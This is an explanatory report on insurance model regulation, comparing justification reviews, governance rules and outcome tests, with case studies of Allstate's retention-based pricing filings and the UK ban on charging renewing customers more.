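# Outcome Tests and Process Rules in Regulators' Oversight of Models

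## Three ways a regulator can check a model

Insurers and banks use statistical models to make many of their decisions. These models are formulas that turn facts about a customer or an investment into a prediction. A car insurer's model, for example, uses a driver's age, address and accident history to predict what that driver's claims will cost, and the insurer sets a price accordingly. Other models help firms decide which customers to accept, which claims to pay, and how much money a bank should hold against losses. Customers rarely see these models and could not easily check them if they did, so government agencies do some of the checking.

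Regulators can check a model in three main ways. In a justification review, the regulator reads the firm's statistical argument that its prices, or the inputs to its model, reflect risk. A process rule governs how the firm builds, documents, supervises and corrects a model. Most process rules concern governance, meaning who inside the firm answers for the model and what records they keep. An outcome test measures the decisions a model has already produced, such as prices or denials, and compares them with a standard.

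The move to mandated outcome testing in US insurance consists more of proposals than of rules in force. Cavanaugh, Merkord and colleagues (2024) reviewed laws and regulations up to May 2024 in *Regulatory Perspectives on Algorithmic Bias and Unfair Discrimination*, a report for a professional body of actuaries, who calculate insurance prices. They found that most activity had centred on governance. Even Colorado, the best-known candidate for a mandated test, had not adopted one as of June 2026.

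### One insurer, three checks

Suppose a fictional car insurer, Larkfield Mutual, adds a credit-based insurance score to its pricing model. The score uses a person's credit history to predict how likely they are to file a claim, not how likely they are to repay a loan. FICO, which introduced these scores in the early 1990s, estimates that about 95 percent of car insurers use them in the states that allow it, according to the NAIC's *Credit-Based Insurance Scores*. (State regulators use the NAIC, or National Association of Insurance Commissioners, to write model rules that states can choose whether to adopt.) The Consumer Federation of America (2023), an advocacy group that wants states to ban the practice, found that drivers with poor credit pay 115 percent more than drivers with excellent credit.

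Larkfield's figures, also invented, are milder and simpler:

| | High-score drivers | Low-score drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Average yearly premium | $1,000 | $1,600 |
| Average yearly claims | $650 | $1,040 |
| Loss ratio | 65% | 65% |
| Share of white customers in this band | 80% | 20% |
| Share of Black customers in this band | 50% | 50% |

The loss ratio is claims paid divided by premiums collected. At 65 percent, Larkfield pays out 65 cents of each premium dollar and keeps 35 cents for expenses and profit.

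For a justification review, Larkfield sends the state a rate filing, the documents a US insurer uses to support its prices. An actuary at the regulator would want several years of claims by score band, the weight the model gives the score, and evidence that the score still predicts claims after the model accounts for age, territory and accident record. Larkfield does well here because its low-score drivers pay 60 percent more in premiums and cost 60 percent more in claims, so the loss ratios match.

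An official enforcing a process rule might not look at the table. They would request a list of the firm's models, the name of the executive responsible for this one, the validation report from before launch, the contract with the company that supplies the scores, and a log of errors and fixes. This evidence shows how the firm manages its model, which can matter a good deal. If the supplier revised its score and a coding mistake moved several thousand careful drivers into the expensive band, a firm that monitors its model could catch the mistake within weeks, while a regulator with only last year's filing would not see it. But Larkfield could also keep perfect records of a model that treats people badly.

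In an outcome test, the regulator ignores Larkfield's reasoning and compares the premiums it charged. White customers pay an average of $1,120 (80 percent pay $1,000 and 20 percent pay $1,600). Black customers pay $1,300, which is $180, or 16 percent, more. The regulator could not have found this gap from the rate filing.

Whether the $180 gap is a failure depends on the allowed factors, the characteristics the test may adjust for before it compares groups. If the regulator lets Larkfield adjust for credit score, the test compares Black and white drivers in the same band, who pay the same, and the gap disappears. Otherwise, the whole $180 stays. A regulator could also compare loss ratios by race. Both are 65 percent, because in this example Black and white drivers in the same band have the same average claims. The same prices therefore pass two outcome tests and may fail another, and choosing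 between the tests is mostly a matter of deciding what insurers owe their customers.

### The statutory rate standard

The regulator reading Larkfield's filing works for a state, for reasons that go back to the nineteenth century. According to the NAIC's *McCarran-Ferguson Act*, a background page on the 1945 federal statute, the US Supreme Court held in 1869 that insurance was not interstate commerce, which left its regulation to the states. After the Court overturned that ruling in 1944, the NAIC proposed a bill to protect state authority, and Congress passed it the next year. Under the act, a federal law does not displace a state's insurance law unless the federal law specifically concerns insurance, but federal antitrust and consumer protection law applies where states fail to regulate. State regulators therefore had good reason to regulate, and the model laws they drafted through the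 NAIC in those years included the standard central to most of this subject, that rates must not be excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory.

Colorado's version defines each word. Under the Colorado Revised Statutes' *Standards for rates* (2020), a rate is excessive if it is likely to produce an unreasonably high long-run profit, or if the insurer's expenses are unreasonably high for the service. It is inadequate if it clearly cannot cover projected losses and expenses, or if its continued use would tend to create a monopoly. The ban on inadequate rates rules out some low prices, since an insurer that charges too little may be unable to pay claims later. A rate is unfairly discriminatory if, allowing for practical limits, differences in customers' prices do not fairly reflect differences in what the insurer expects to spend on them.

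Loss ratios give regulators a rough check on whether rates are excessive or inadequate. AM Best, a credit rating agency for insurers, reported that the loss ratio for US personal car insurance in the first half of the year fell from 77.1 in 2023 to 67.6 in 2024 and 61.2 in 2025. Claims costs kept rising, but premiums rose faster because insurers had won rate increases. A falling ratio can therefore be a sign of overcharging or of an industry recovering from prices that were too low, and regulators can't tell which from the ratio alone. The ratio is also an average of past results. A mild winter will lower it, and a few bad crashes can dominate it when the group of customers is small.

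In insurance, to discriminate is to tell risks apart, and it is unfair only when price differences do not match cost differences. Chibanda (2022), in *Defining Discrimination in Insurance*, stresses that this standard concerns how a model's inputs relate to expected costs, whereas "disproportionate impact" concerns the prices that different groups are charged. Neither the 1945 Act nor the NAIC's 1947 model law on unfair trade practices barred insurers from using race itself as a pricing factor. States set their own rules. Some prohibit any use of race in car insurance pricing, while others restrict it for decisions such as renewal and cancellation but not for pricing.

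The legal standard for using an input like a credit score is low. Colorado's statute lets an insurer classify customers by any difference that it can show has a probable effect on losses or expenses. The insurer does not have to explain why the effect exists. Critics of credit scoring object most strongly to this, because a score might predict claims partly by standing in for race or income.

In a 2007 report to Congress, which Chibanda summarises, the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, examined whether a score was acting as a stand-in for race. Its staff first found that, within racial groups, people with higher scores still had lower predicted risk, so the score could not be merely a stand-in for race. They then checked whether average risk differed between groups, which a proxy effect requires, and found some proxy effect. Finally, they added race, ethnicity and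 income to the statistical model as controls, which reduced the score's effect on predicted risk but did not eliminate it.

The traditional standard does not clearly account for this mixed result. A score that loses part of its predictive power under such controls still has a probable effect on losses, and an ordinary rate filing would not reveal that drop because the controls require data on race. Regulators seem aware of the limit. Cavanaugh and colleagues sent a survey to the insurance commissioners of all fifty states. Only ten answered, and most of them said that actuarial soundness alone, meaning that rates match expected costs, does not satisfy their concerns about unfair discrimination. Many of the ten had been active in national discussions of the issue, so they may be more worried than the other commissioners.

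Some legislators want to widen the standard itself. The National Council of Insurance Legislators, an association of state lawmakers, has a model bill that keeps the three-part test and adds that proxy discrimination is unfairly discriminatory in every kind of insurance (NCOIL's *Property/Casualty Insurance Modernization Act* (2026)). The bill has no force until a state enacts it, and much would depend on how the law defines proxy discrimination. According to Chibanda, the council's 2021 draft defined it as intentional on the insurer's part, and a credit score from a supplier would seldom meet that condition.

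### Estimating race from a name and an address

Larkfield could not, in practice, fill in the last two rows of its own table. Property and casualty insurers, which cover cars and homes, typically collect no protected characteristic except gender, according to the American Academy of Actuaries' *Sourcing Protected Class Information in P&C Insurance* (2022). To start, an insurer would have to pay to change its policy systems, and in some states legislators would have to change the law first. Customers who suspect that the information will affect their coverage might refuse to answer or answer falsely. An insurer that is barred from using race in pricing also has a reason not to collect it.

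The cheap alternative is to estimate race from what the insurer already has. The method that insurance regulators discuss most is BIFSG, short for Bayesian Improved First Name and Surname Geocoding. For a person with surname *s* and first name *f* who lives in area *g*, the probability of belonging to racial group *r* is

$$P(r \mid s,f,g)=\frac{w_r}{\sum_{k} w_k}, \qquad \text{where } w_r = P(r \mid s)\,P(g \mid r)\,P(f \mid r)$$

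Each group's weight, *w*, starts with *P(r | s)*, the share of people with that surname who belong to group *r*. The method multiplies this by the share of group *r* that lives in the area and by the share of group *r* that has the first name. Dividing each weight by the total gives probabilities that sum to one.

Online College Math Teacher's *Testing racial predictions with BISG* (2026), a blog post about the method and its older version, BISG, which leaves out the first name, works through the example of a customer named Mary Johnson in Essex County, New Jersey. Nationally, 34 percent of people called Johnson are Black and 54 percent are white, so on the surname alone the odds that she is Black rather than white are about 0.63 to 1. The blogger's results imply that a Black American is about 6.6 times as likely as a white American to live in Essex County, which raises the odds to about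 4.2 to 1. The name Mary is about 0.69 times as common among Black Americans as among white Americans, which lowers the odds to about 2.9 to 1. With the remaining groups included, the estimated probability is 72 percent that she is Black and 25 percent that she is white.

The multiplication is valid only if surname, first name and location are independent of one another within each racial group. Among Black Americans, for example, the surname Johnson must not help predict where a person lives. This assumption clearly fails in some cases. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, point out that relatives who share a surname often live near each other. Dasanaike and Imai (2026), in *Using Embedding Models to Improve Probabilistic Race Prediction*, give the example of Chinese, Korean, Japanese and Vietnamese Americans, whom the Census counts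 together as Asian although they have different surnames and tend to live in different neighbourhoods.

The method also needs tables of names by race. The US Census Bureau did not publish one for first names until April 2026, when it also updated its surname table. Both tables leave out any name held by fewer than 100 people. About 10 percent of Americans have an unlisted surname. Analysts usually substitute the national racial mix for the missing entry, so the surname no longer affects the result. Dasanaike and Imai found in voter records from North Carolina and Florida that this happens to 16 to 18 percent of Asian voters, compared with 6 to 11 percent of white voters.

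An outcome test only needs to be right about averages over many thousands of customers, not about Mary Johnson individually. But errors about individuals do not reliably cancel out, and they can make a measured gap too small or too large. Regulators disagree about whether this is tolerable. Three of the ten in the survey by Cavanaugh and colleagues rejected BIFSG as a way to infer race, and one respondent cited a high error rate.

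### When to regulate outputs and when to regulate management

Regulators in other fields have faced the same choice of tools. The standard account, *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003), divides a firm's activity into planning, acting and output, and sorts rules by the stage at which the government intervenes. Performance-based rules set a result that the firm must reach and let it choose the method. Technology-based rules prescribe the method. Management-based rules require the firm to analyse its own risks, write a plan for controlling them and, usually, follow it.

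In their analysis, the best kind depends on two costs to the government. The first is the cost of measuring the output, or something closely correlated with it. If that is low, the regulator can set a performance standard and let firms find the cheapest way to meet it. The second is the cost of working out a good method for firms to follow. If firms resemble each other and their technology is stable, the regulator can work out one method and require it of everybody. When outputs are hard to measure and firms differ widely, neither approach is practical. The case for management rules is strongest then, because firms know far more about their own operations than the government does.

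Food safety is one example. Inspectors at American meat plants used to rely on looking at and smelling carcasses, which does not detect microbes. Since 1996 the Department of Agriculture has required each plant to identify the hazards at every stage of its process, choose the points where it can control them, set a limit for each point, monitor it and keep records. The department does not tell the plant which limits to choose.

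Coglianese and Lazer warn that rules requiring firms to plan can fail. If the regulator cannot get a firm to take the public goal seriously in its planning, the firm is unlikely to carry out any part of the plan that costs it money. Massachusetts, for instance, required large users of toxic chemicals to write plans for using less, but did not require them to follow the plans.

In these terms, an outcome test is a performance-based rule and a governance rule is a management-based one. Justification review fits less neatly. It is perhaps closest to a management-based rule under which the government must approve the plan, except that the insurer must defend a particular price as well as how it set that price. Applied to models, the account predicts that regulators will use outcome tests where they can easily measure results, and governance rules where firms use very different models whose effects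 are hard to observe. Car premiums fall between the two. Each customer's exact premium is on file but their race is not, and estimating race with BIFSG is easy but introduces error.

The following sections test this account against cases, but one of its assumptions already looks doubtful for insurance. Coglianese and Lazer take the purpose of a rule as given and consider only how to achieve it. Larkfield's regulator could easily estimate the $180 gap and still not know whether it broke any rule, because the traditional standard requires only that prices follow costs. Where lawmakers have not decided which gaps are wrong, a regulator may settle for governance rules even though the gaps are easy to measure, and the framework would have predicted the wrong instrument.

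## Allstate's retention model in US rate filings

In 2013 Allstate, one of the largest US car insurers, filed new prices in Maryland that raised a question the traditional rate standard does address, unlike the one raised by Larkfield's $180 gap. Allstate wanted to use predictions of which customers would tolerate a price increase to help set the size of each customer's increase. Maryland's regulators refused, and their file is the most detailed public record of how such a plan works. The Markup, a non-profit news organisation, found the file in a public database and analysed it in 2020 with the consumer group Consumer Reports.

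### From a risk estimate to a price

Allstate had built a new model of what each customer's claims would cost, and considered it more accurate than the model behind its existing prices. The two models often produced very different prices. The Markup describes a 36-year-old man in Prince George's County who was paying more than $7,500 every six months, although his price under the new model was $3,750. Other customers were paying hundreds or thousands of dollars less than their price under the new model.

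Allstate called the new model's price the "indicated" premium. It feared that large, sudden changes would send customers to competitors, so it proposed to charge a "selected" premium at first, between the current price and the indicated one. Insurers had long used judgement to soften rate changes, but Allstate set the softened price separately for almost every customer, using what it called retention models.

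One of these models predicted whether a customer would renew after receiving a renewal letter. The other predicted whether a customer would leave partway through a policy. Their inputs included the customer's current premium and insurance score, and the renewal model also used recent price changes and the number of past renewals. When Colorado regulators asked how Allstate picked a price for each customer, Allstate (2016) listed four conditions, which amount to a maximisation problem. Customer *i* has a current premium *c*, an indicated premium *d* and a selected premium *p*, and *r(p)* is the number of that customer's vehicles that Allstate expects to keep at the selected price:

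$$\max_{p}\ \sum_i r_i(p_i)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \begin{cases}\min(c_i,d_i)\le p_i\le \max(c_i,d_i)\\[2pt] \ell\le (p_i-c_i)/c_i\le u\\[2pt] \sum_i p_i=\sum_i c_i\end{cases}$$

Allstate chose prices to keep as many vehicles as it could while holding every price between the old and new estimates, limiting each percentage change to a set range (from *ℓ* to *u*), and leaving total premium the same. Because the total is fixed, a lower price for one customer must be offset by charging others more. Allstate loses the fewest vehicles if it charges more to people who are unlikely to leave, so loyal customers can end up paying more even if nobody writes an instruction to charge them more. Allstate varied its models by state, so the Maryland version may have differed in detail.

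Allstate applied the selected price as a multiplier on the customer's ordinary premium. It looked up the multiplier using the customer's territory, the gender and birthdate of the oldest driver, and the years spent with a previous insurer. Allstate told Colorado that its choice of these variables, which resemble normal pricing factors, was somewhat arbitrary. Together they identified individual policies almost as precisely as a policy number would, so testing whether each one predicted claims would have been the wrong check for a regulator to make.

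### What the customer records showed

The Maryland file lists all three premiums for 92,792 policies. The Markup dropped 70 that it could not match to census data and found that the rest fell into three groups.

| Proposed change | Policies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No change, or a decrease of up to 0.5% | 48,700 | 52.5% |
| Increase of up to about 5% | 42,191 | 45.5% |
| Increase of 9.5% to 20% | 1,831 | 2.0% |

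To find out what separated the groups, The Markup trained a decision tree, a model that sorts cases through a series of yes-or-no questions, on 80 percent of the records and tested it on the rest. The tree could use price, age, gender, years with the previous insurer, and the income and racial make-up of the zip code, but it needed only price. Customers faced a large increase if they were paying more than $1,883.97 for six months and their indicated premium was at least $381 higher. The tree sorted 99.69 percent of the test records correctly. That figure slightly overstates its performance, since telling increases from decreases is easy once the gap between the current and indicated premiums is known, but the tree also identified 356 of the 366 large increases.

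Such a sharp cutoff is odd for a model with dozens of inputs. It may come less from the retention predictions than from limits that Allstate's staff set by hand. Allstate told Maryland that it selected the premium through an iterative process with constraints for customer disruption and "business considerations". In Louisiana, it described a 20 percent maximum as a business constraint that it could change. The Markup could not examine the process itself, so its analysis shows who would have paid more but not which part of the system was responsible.

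Two 32-year-old men in Prince George's County show the effect. Both were paying about 82 percent of their indicated premium.

| | Cheaper policy | Dearer policy |
|---|---|---|
| Current premium | $814.48 | $2,617.42 |
| Indicated premium (approximate) | $992 | $3,185 |
| Selected premium | $853.65 | $3,139.87 |
| Increase | $39.17 (4.8%) | $522.45 (20.0%) |
| Share of the gap closed | 22% | 92% |

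The man with the more expensive policy would have paid 99 percent of his indicated premium, and the other man 86 percent. Neither would have paid more than Allstate thought it cost to insure him. The plan was unfair in how differently it would have treated them, since Allstate would have asked one man to make up nearly the whole shortfall at once and excused the other from most of it.

Customers who were paying too much have a stronger complaint. The Markup called the plan a "suckers list" mainly because of the 20 percent increases, but the label fits this larger group better. Half of them were due a cut of more than $150, and the median cut on offer was $1.92. One man was paying $6,149.75, had an indicated premium of $1,795.52, and would have received a cut of $5.83. In total, these customers would have missed out on more than $10.5 million in the first six months.

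Colorado's regulators raised the same problem with Allstate in 2016, asking how customers whose current price was far from their indicated price would ever reach it. Allstate replied that it might revise its estimates every one to three years, and that jumping to each new one would make prices swing. This is a fair reason to move slowly, but it applies equally to increases and decreases, and few customers leave because a discount is too big. A better defence is that other customers must pay for the discounts, so a cap on increases requires a cap on decreases, but the Maryland figures don't support it. If everyone had stayed, the 1,831 large increases alone would have raised at least $328,000 every six months, while all the discounts together would have cost about $120,000.

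The Markup also found that men, customers aged 41 to 62, and people in zip codes where at least three-quarters of residents were not white were overrepresented among customers due large increases. Customers aged 63 or older made up 19 percent of policies but 26 percent of those due a discount. Since the tree could identify the large increases from price alone, these patterns probably reflect who was already paying high premiums. That would not make them harmless, but if a regulator had allowed an adjustment for current price, most of the disparity in large increases would probably have disappeared.

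### Why Maryland refused

After a conference call in December 2013 about how Allstate assigned its multipliers, the company sent Maryland regulators lists of the variables in its models and a table with the current, indicated and selected premium for each tiny group of customers. The Markup went through hundreds of Allstate's filings and found no other with this level of detail.

The table made the review partly an outcome test. Maryland's staff could read Allstate's argument for the plan, as in any justification review, but they could also see how the plan would affect each customer and compare customers. They measured proposed prices rather than charged ones, which was easy because it needed no data on race.

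Geoffrey Cabin, a regulator at the Maryland Insurance Administration, rejected the filing in May 2014. He wrote that Allstate was not limiting increases in a way that treated "all insureds with like insuring or risk characteristics equally". He objected to unequal limits, so Allstate could still limit increases by applying the same rule to everybody.

Allstate's letters to other states contain its fullest defence. It argued that regulators had already approved the current premium as a sound estimate of costs, that the new model's premium was also sound, and that any price between two sound estimates must be sound. But the range between the two estimates is widest where the old model was most wrong. For the man paying $6,149.75, Allstate's reasoning would justify any price from its latest estimate of $1,796 up to his current premium, which is more than three times as high.

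Louisiana's regulators asked whether two identical risks could pay different prices. Allstate (2015) answered that it counted customers as identical only if they matched on every characteristic in both the old and new models. It had checked for such pairs in several states and found none. Under that definition, regulators could hardly ever find unfair discrimination, because no two customers match on every characteristic in a detailed enough model. Cabin's test of "like" characteristics is looser, and a regulator can apply it only by comparing customers.

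Allstate also tied retention to costs. In its example, acquiring a new customer costs 15 percent of premium and keeping an existing one costs 5 percent, so raising the share of renewing customers from 90 to 92 percent cuts average expenses from 6.0 to 5.8 percent of premium. The saving is real, but if customers who stay cost less to serve, that is a reason to charge them less.

### How the plan got through elsewhere

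In its 2015 letter, Allstate listed 26 states where it was using the new risk model with the multiplier, but only five where regulators had approved the combination. Many states let insurers charge a new rate without waiting for approval. By 2020, The Markup had found ten states where Allstate's current plans mentioned a retention model: Arizona, Arkansas, Illinois, Iowa, Michigan, Missouri, Nebraska, Oklahoma, Tennessee and Wisconsin. The Markup could not tell whether those models worked as the Maryland model would have.

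Only Arkansas would explain its decision. A spokesperson said state law bars insurers from grouping customers by race, colour, creed or national origin, and so did not prohibit a retention model. Regulators elsewhere may not have known they were accepting anything unusual. Allstate said it used retention models in Nevada, West Virginia and New Mexico. Nevada officials knew of none, West Virginia found no record of one, and New Mexico had approved the filing without review, which is its normal practice. Rich Piazza, chief actuary at Louisiana's insurance department, said of insurers that "they just don't tell you unless you ask the right set of questions".

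Some regulators did ask, and they objected without needing Maryland's table. Florida's objected to basing premiums on a customer's "modeled reaction to rate changes". Piazza's office would not let Allstate use the plan because its increases depended on how likely a customer was to leave. Georgia rejected a later version in 2019, although Allstate argued that regulators had already approved every variable in it and that the changes would not raise total revenue. Regulators who know about a retention model can therefore refuse it on principle. Customer-level results are more useful when nobody has mentioned the model, because the unequal caps would still show up in the prices.

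Maryland's refusal also did little to warn other states. The public database labels the filing "withdrawn" because Allstate withdrew it after receiving the denial. When Louisiana asked in 2015 which states had disapproved the plan, Allstate said none had, and listed Maryland among the withdrawals. When Sankin requested the denial letter for The Markup (*Allstate Rate Filing Decision Letters*, 2019), Maryland replied that it did not have the document. The Markup received a copy only after asking again.

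### Bulletins against price optimization

Pricing by a customer's willingness to pay, rather than by risk alone, is called price optimization. In October 2014, five months after rejecting Allstate's plan, Maryland became the first state to declare the practice illegal. According to Insurance Journal's *Price Optimization and Insurance* (2026), the state's bulletin covered almost any variation in premiums for reasons other than the risk of loss. One model it described factored in whether a customer had complained, since people who complain are less likely to accept an increase. Ohio, California, New York and Florida had issued their own bulletins by May 2015.

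The NAIC adopted a white paper that November. As quoted by Consumer Reports (2020), it listed four practices as inconsistent with the ban on unfairly discriminatory rates: pricing by price sensitivity, by propensity to shop around, by propensity to ask questions or complain, and by "Retention Adjustment at an Individual Level". Eight months later Allstate told Ohio that it was using retention models in 23 states.

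Consumer Reports wrote to state commissioners in 2020 asking for more bulletins. In February 2026, Insurance Journal counted at least 18 states plus Washington, D.C., with bulletins, the same number The Markup had counted six years earlier. A bulletin also leaves the regulator to find the practice and prove that it fits the definition, whereas the UK's later rule applied to renewal prices themselves. Allstate could dispute the definition. It told investors in 2011 that it called its use of underwriting information, pricing and discounts "price optimization", but in 2019 it told Georgia that its plan did not use price optimization and that people defined the term too inconsistently to say what it was.

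Allstate received The Markup's statistics and code before publication and did not dispute the statistics. It said that its plans complied with state law and that the reporting was misleading because the company had never used the Maryland plan. Allstate did not use that plan, so the figures above describe what it proposed, not what any customer paid.

### The California case

California's insurance department approved Allstate's plan in 2011, although the state seemed better protected than most. Under Proposition 103, which voters passed in 1988, insurers must base car premiums mainly on driving record, mileage and years of experience, and may add only factors that the insurance commissioner has approved, which do not include willingness to pay. In 2015 the department banned price optimization and told any insurer using it to file a new plan. Allstate did not file one.

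That August, Andrea Stevenson, a customer for more than 25 years, filed a class action in federal court. In 2016 the judge paused the case to let the commissioner investigate. According to *Still No Consensus On Price Optimization In Calif* (2016), a note by the law firm Carlton Fields, the judge also accepted that customers whose rates reflect price optimization suffer an injury.

The evidence became public in 2022. According to The Markup's *Newly Public Documents Allege Allstate Overcharged Loyal California Customers $1 billion*, Edward Cimini, an actuary at the insurance department, testified that Allstate had given smaller discounts than costs justified to drivers with more than 39 years' experience, a group unlikely to shop around. Every factor was lawful, and the alleged abuse lay in the size of the discounts. Besides Allstate's submissions to the state, Cimini had internal company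 documents and employees' depositions. Allstate denied ever using price optimization in California and pointed out that the department had approved the plan.

Consumer Watchdog's *Case Update*, by an advocacy group that took part in the proceeding, gives its actuary's estimate of the overcharge as $1.03 billion from 2012 to 2021. The parties settled for $25 million. Tycko & Zavareei's *Federal Court Approves $25 Million Class Action Settlement Regarding Allstate Auto Insurance* (2024), a notice from one of the customers' law firms, puts the number of affected policyholders at more than 1.2 million, or about $21 each before legal fees. Allstate admitted no wrongdoing but filed a new California plan and agreed to stop using any form of price optimization there. The settlement ended the matter in court and at the department, so neither the court nor the department ruled on whether the plan approved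 in 2011 had broken the law.

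## The UK ban on charging renewing customers more

British insurers also charged more to customers they expected to stay, as Allstate's retention models would have done. But the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which oversees how UK financial firms treat their customers, responded with a rule about the price itself. In price walking, as the practice is known, an insurer attracts a new customer with a low price and then raises it at each renewal. Insurers used complex models to identify the customers least likely to leave, and some of those customers ended up paying very high prices.

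The FCA began a study of home and motor insurance in October 2018. According to its summary page, *General insurance pricing practices market study*, 6 million policyholders paid high prices in 2018. They would have saved £1.2 billion in total, or about £200 each, if they had paid the average price for their risk. Many wrongly believed that their renewal price was competitive. The FCA's *An evaluation of our General Insurance Pricing Practices (GIPP) remedies Technical Annex* (2025) repeats the study's example of a typical motor risk, for which new customers paid £285 on average and customers who had stayed more than five years paid £370.

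Some of the extra money from renewing customers paid for the low prices that drew in new ones, so a ban was likely to cost somebody money. In the policy statement that introduced the final rules, *General insurance pricing practices market study* (2021), the FCA accepted that prices could rise for people who shop around regularly, including younger people. On average, motor insurance customers under 45 had been with their insurer for less than two years, and those aged 65 or over for more than four.

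### Checking one renewal

The ban took effect on 1 January 2022. Under *ICOBS 6B Home insurance and motor insurance pricing*, a chapter of the FCA's rulebook, a firm must not set a renewal price higher than the "equivalent new business price", which is what it would charge the same customer for the same policy if they were new and had come through the same sales channel. Channels include the telephone and the insurer's own website, and each price comparison website counts as a separate channel.

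Suppose a customer, Helen, bought car insurance through a comparison website last year for £350. When her insurer prepares her renewal notice on 3 March, it runs her current details, including her extra year of driving, through the model it uses for new customers from that website.

| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Price for a new customer with Helen's details | £460 |
| Cashback the insurer gives new customers from that website | −£40 |
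| Equivalent new business price | £420 |
| Renewal price the insurer had planned | £445 |
| Amount over the limit | £25 |

The insurer must take at least £25 off Helen's £445 renewal price, and it can charge less than £420 for any reason. It can't justify £445 by pointing out that a new customer would pay £490 by telephone. If it cuts its prices for new customers a week later, Helen's notice still complies, because the rule applies on the day the firm prepares the notice. A supervisor could repeat the calculation with Helen's details and that day's pricing model and list of discounts.

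Nobody needs to know or estimate Helen's race, because the test compares her renewal price with the price she would get as a new customer. For the same reason, there is little room to dispute which factors are allowed, the question that decided whether Larkfield's $180 gap remained. The insurer may use any lawful risk factor that it uses for new customers, but it may not charge Helen more for having been a customer longer. Some insurers asked the FCA to list the risk factors that firms could use, but it declined because a list would limit firms' freedom to price according to risk.

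It is not always clear what a renewing customer would pay as a new customer. Some insurers give new customers a discount for getting a quote well before the policy starts, but renewing customers have no comparable quote date. The FCA lets each firm decide how to handle this, provided the result does not systematically penalise long-standing customers. A "closed book", a product that few or no new customers buy, has no meaningful new-customer price. The firm must instead use the price of its most similar product on sale, and the FCA admits that choosing one is subjective.

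The Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between customers and financial firms, can apply the rule to a single complaint. In a case about an Aviva renewal, the Ombudsman looked for the new-customer price on the day Aviva generated the renewal invitation. It did not find that Aviva had acted unfairly, though Aviva accepted that a system error had made one of its quotes wrong.

### Reports and attestations

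Insurers do these calculations themselves, so the FCA added process rules to check whether they did them properly. Firms had to keep records showing how their pricing complied and send the FCA yearly pricing data that let it compare customers by tenure, the number of years they had held a policy. By 31 March each year, a senior manager had to attest that the firm had complied throughout the previous year, or explain why they could not. The FCA said it would look to hold both the firm and that manager to account if it found price walking.

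The package also required insurers to have processes for checking that products offered fair value, and to let customers cancel automatic renewal by any method they could use to buy a policy.

The FCA has since removed some of the reporting. Its *Data Decommissioning (No 2) Instrument 2025* abolished the attestation from 1 August 2025. The regulator said it had "more proportionate ways" to keep senior managers accountable, according to Insurance Age's *FCA looks at removing further unnecessary data reporting*. The *Data Decommissioning Instrument 2026* then ended three of the pricing returns from 1 April 2026, including the two separate returns on closed books. The main returns continue, but in 2021 the FCA had wanted separate data on closed books because the price comparison is weakest there.

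### The 2025 evaluation

In July 2025, four FCA economists assessed the reforms in *An evaluation of our General Insurance Pricing Practices (GIPP) remedies* (Chan, Maxwell and colleagues, 2025). They used policy records from 16 home insurers, which held about 80 percent of their market, and 13 motor insurers, which held about 57 percent of theirs. The records covered roughly a tenth of each firm's customers from the start of 2019 to March 2024.

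| Average price | New customers | Existing customers | Existing minus new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home, 2019–2021 | £176.64 | £272.02 | +£95.38 |
| Home, 2022–early 2024 | £222.36 | £271.53 | +£49.17 |
| Motor, 2019–2021 | £458.24 | £437.48 | −£20.76 |
| Motor, 2022–early 2024 | £569.38 | £460.19 | −£109.19 |

The gap between what new and existing customers paid for home insurance nearly halved, but only because new customers paid £46 more. Existing customers paid almost exactly what they had before, although prices in general rose quickly in those years. In motor insurance, a wider gap is the sign of success, because long-standing customers are cheaper to insure but had been paying nearly as much as new ones before the ban.

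These are averages over different people, so the remaining £49 does not mean that home insurers were breaking the rule. Profit margins are a better comparison because they account for expected claims. Margins still rose with tenure after 2022, but much less steeply.

#### The effect on prices

To find out whether the ban lowered prices overall, the economists had to separate it from inflation and the pandemic. It applied to every firm on the same day, which left no unaffected group for comparison. They relied instead on the fact that some insurers had price-walked more than others. They sorted policies into about 15,000 groupings, each with the same insurer, intermediary, channel and type of cover, and estimated how quickly margins rose with tenure in each grouping *g* during 2021:

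$$\text{margin}_i=\pi_g\,\text{tenure}_i+\text{controls}_i+\varepsilon_i$$

The margin is the share of the price left over after expected claims, so a *π* of 0.03 means that it rises by three percentage points for each year a customer stays. The second step tests whether prices fell further after the ban in groupings with a higher *π*:

$$\text{price}_i=\alpha_g+\tau_t+\beta\,(\hat\pi_g\times\text{after}_i)+\varepsilon_i$$

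Here *α* accounts for fixed differences between groupings, *τ* accounts for anything that moved all prices in a given month, and *after* is 1 for policies that began under the ban and 0 for earlier ones. For motor insurance, *β* was −247. The economists multiplied this by the fall in average *π*, which their figures imply was about 0.027, and got a saving of £6.63 per policy (95 percent confidence interval £0.68 to £12.59).

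That is a little over 1 percent of the average motor premium. Across 27.9 million policies it is £185 million a year, or about £1.6 billion over ten years if the saving lasts. The FCA had forecast savings of £2.5 billion for motor and £4.2 billion in total. For home insurance, Chan and colleagues found no statistically significant effect. They suggest the home insurance market may be too concentrated for the ban to have increased competition much, or the effect may have been too small for their method to detect.

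Even the motor result is fragile. It comes from an analysis that drops the most extreme prices. The FCA's annex reports four alternatives, which keep more of those prices, add control variables or simplify the first step. All four estimate lower prices, but none of the estimates is statistically significant for the motor market as a whole. The standard errors also leave out the uncertainty in the estimate of *π*, so the true range is probably wider.

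The method also assumes that the ban did not affect prices in groupings with little price walking. If insurers raised those prices to recover lost profit, the comparison would overstate the saving. It could also understate the saving, because many firms told the FCA that they had changed their pricing before January 2022.

The annex's most puzzling estimates are the separate ones for new and renewing motor customers. *β* was −614 for new customers and −320 for renewing ones, so new-customer prices fell most, relative to other groupings, where insurers had price-walked most. Under the theory behind the ban, they should have risen most there, since those insurers presumably had the largest introductory discounts to withdraw. Comparison websites accounted for 42 percent of the groupings with above-median price walking and only 5 percent of the others, so a separate trend in website prices could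 partly explain this. Chan and colleagues left these separate estimates out of their main report because they found them too hard to interpret.

#### Breaches and costs

FCA supervisors used the attestations, the pricing data and reports from customers to look for breaches. They concluded that most breaches came from technical errors, such as a system failing to update the price when a customer's details changed. A few firms had misunderstood the rules, and the supervisors found no evidence of deliberate avoidance. Such errors remained common, but the FCA did not consider them unreasonably so.

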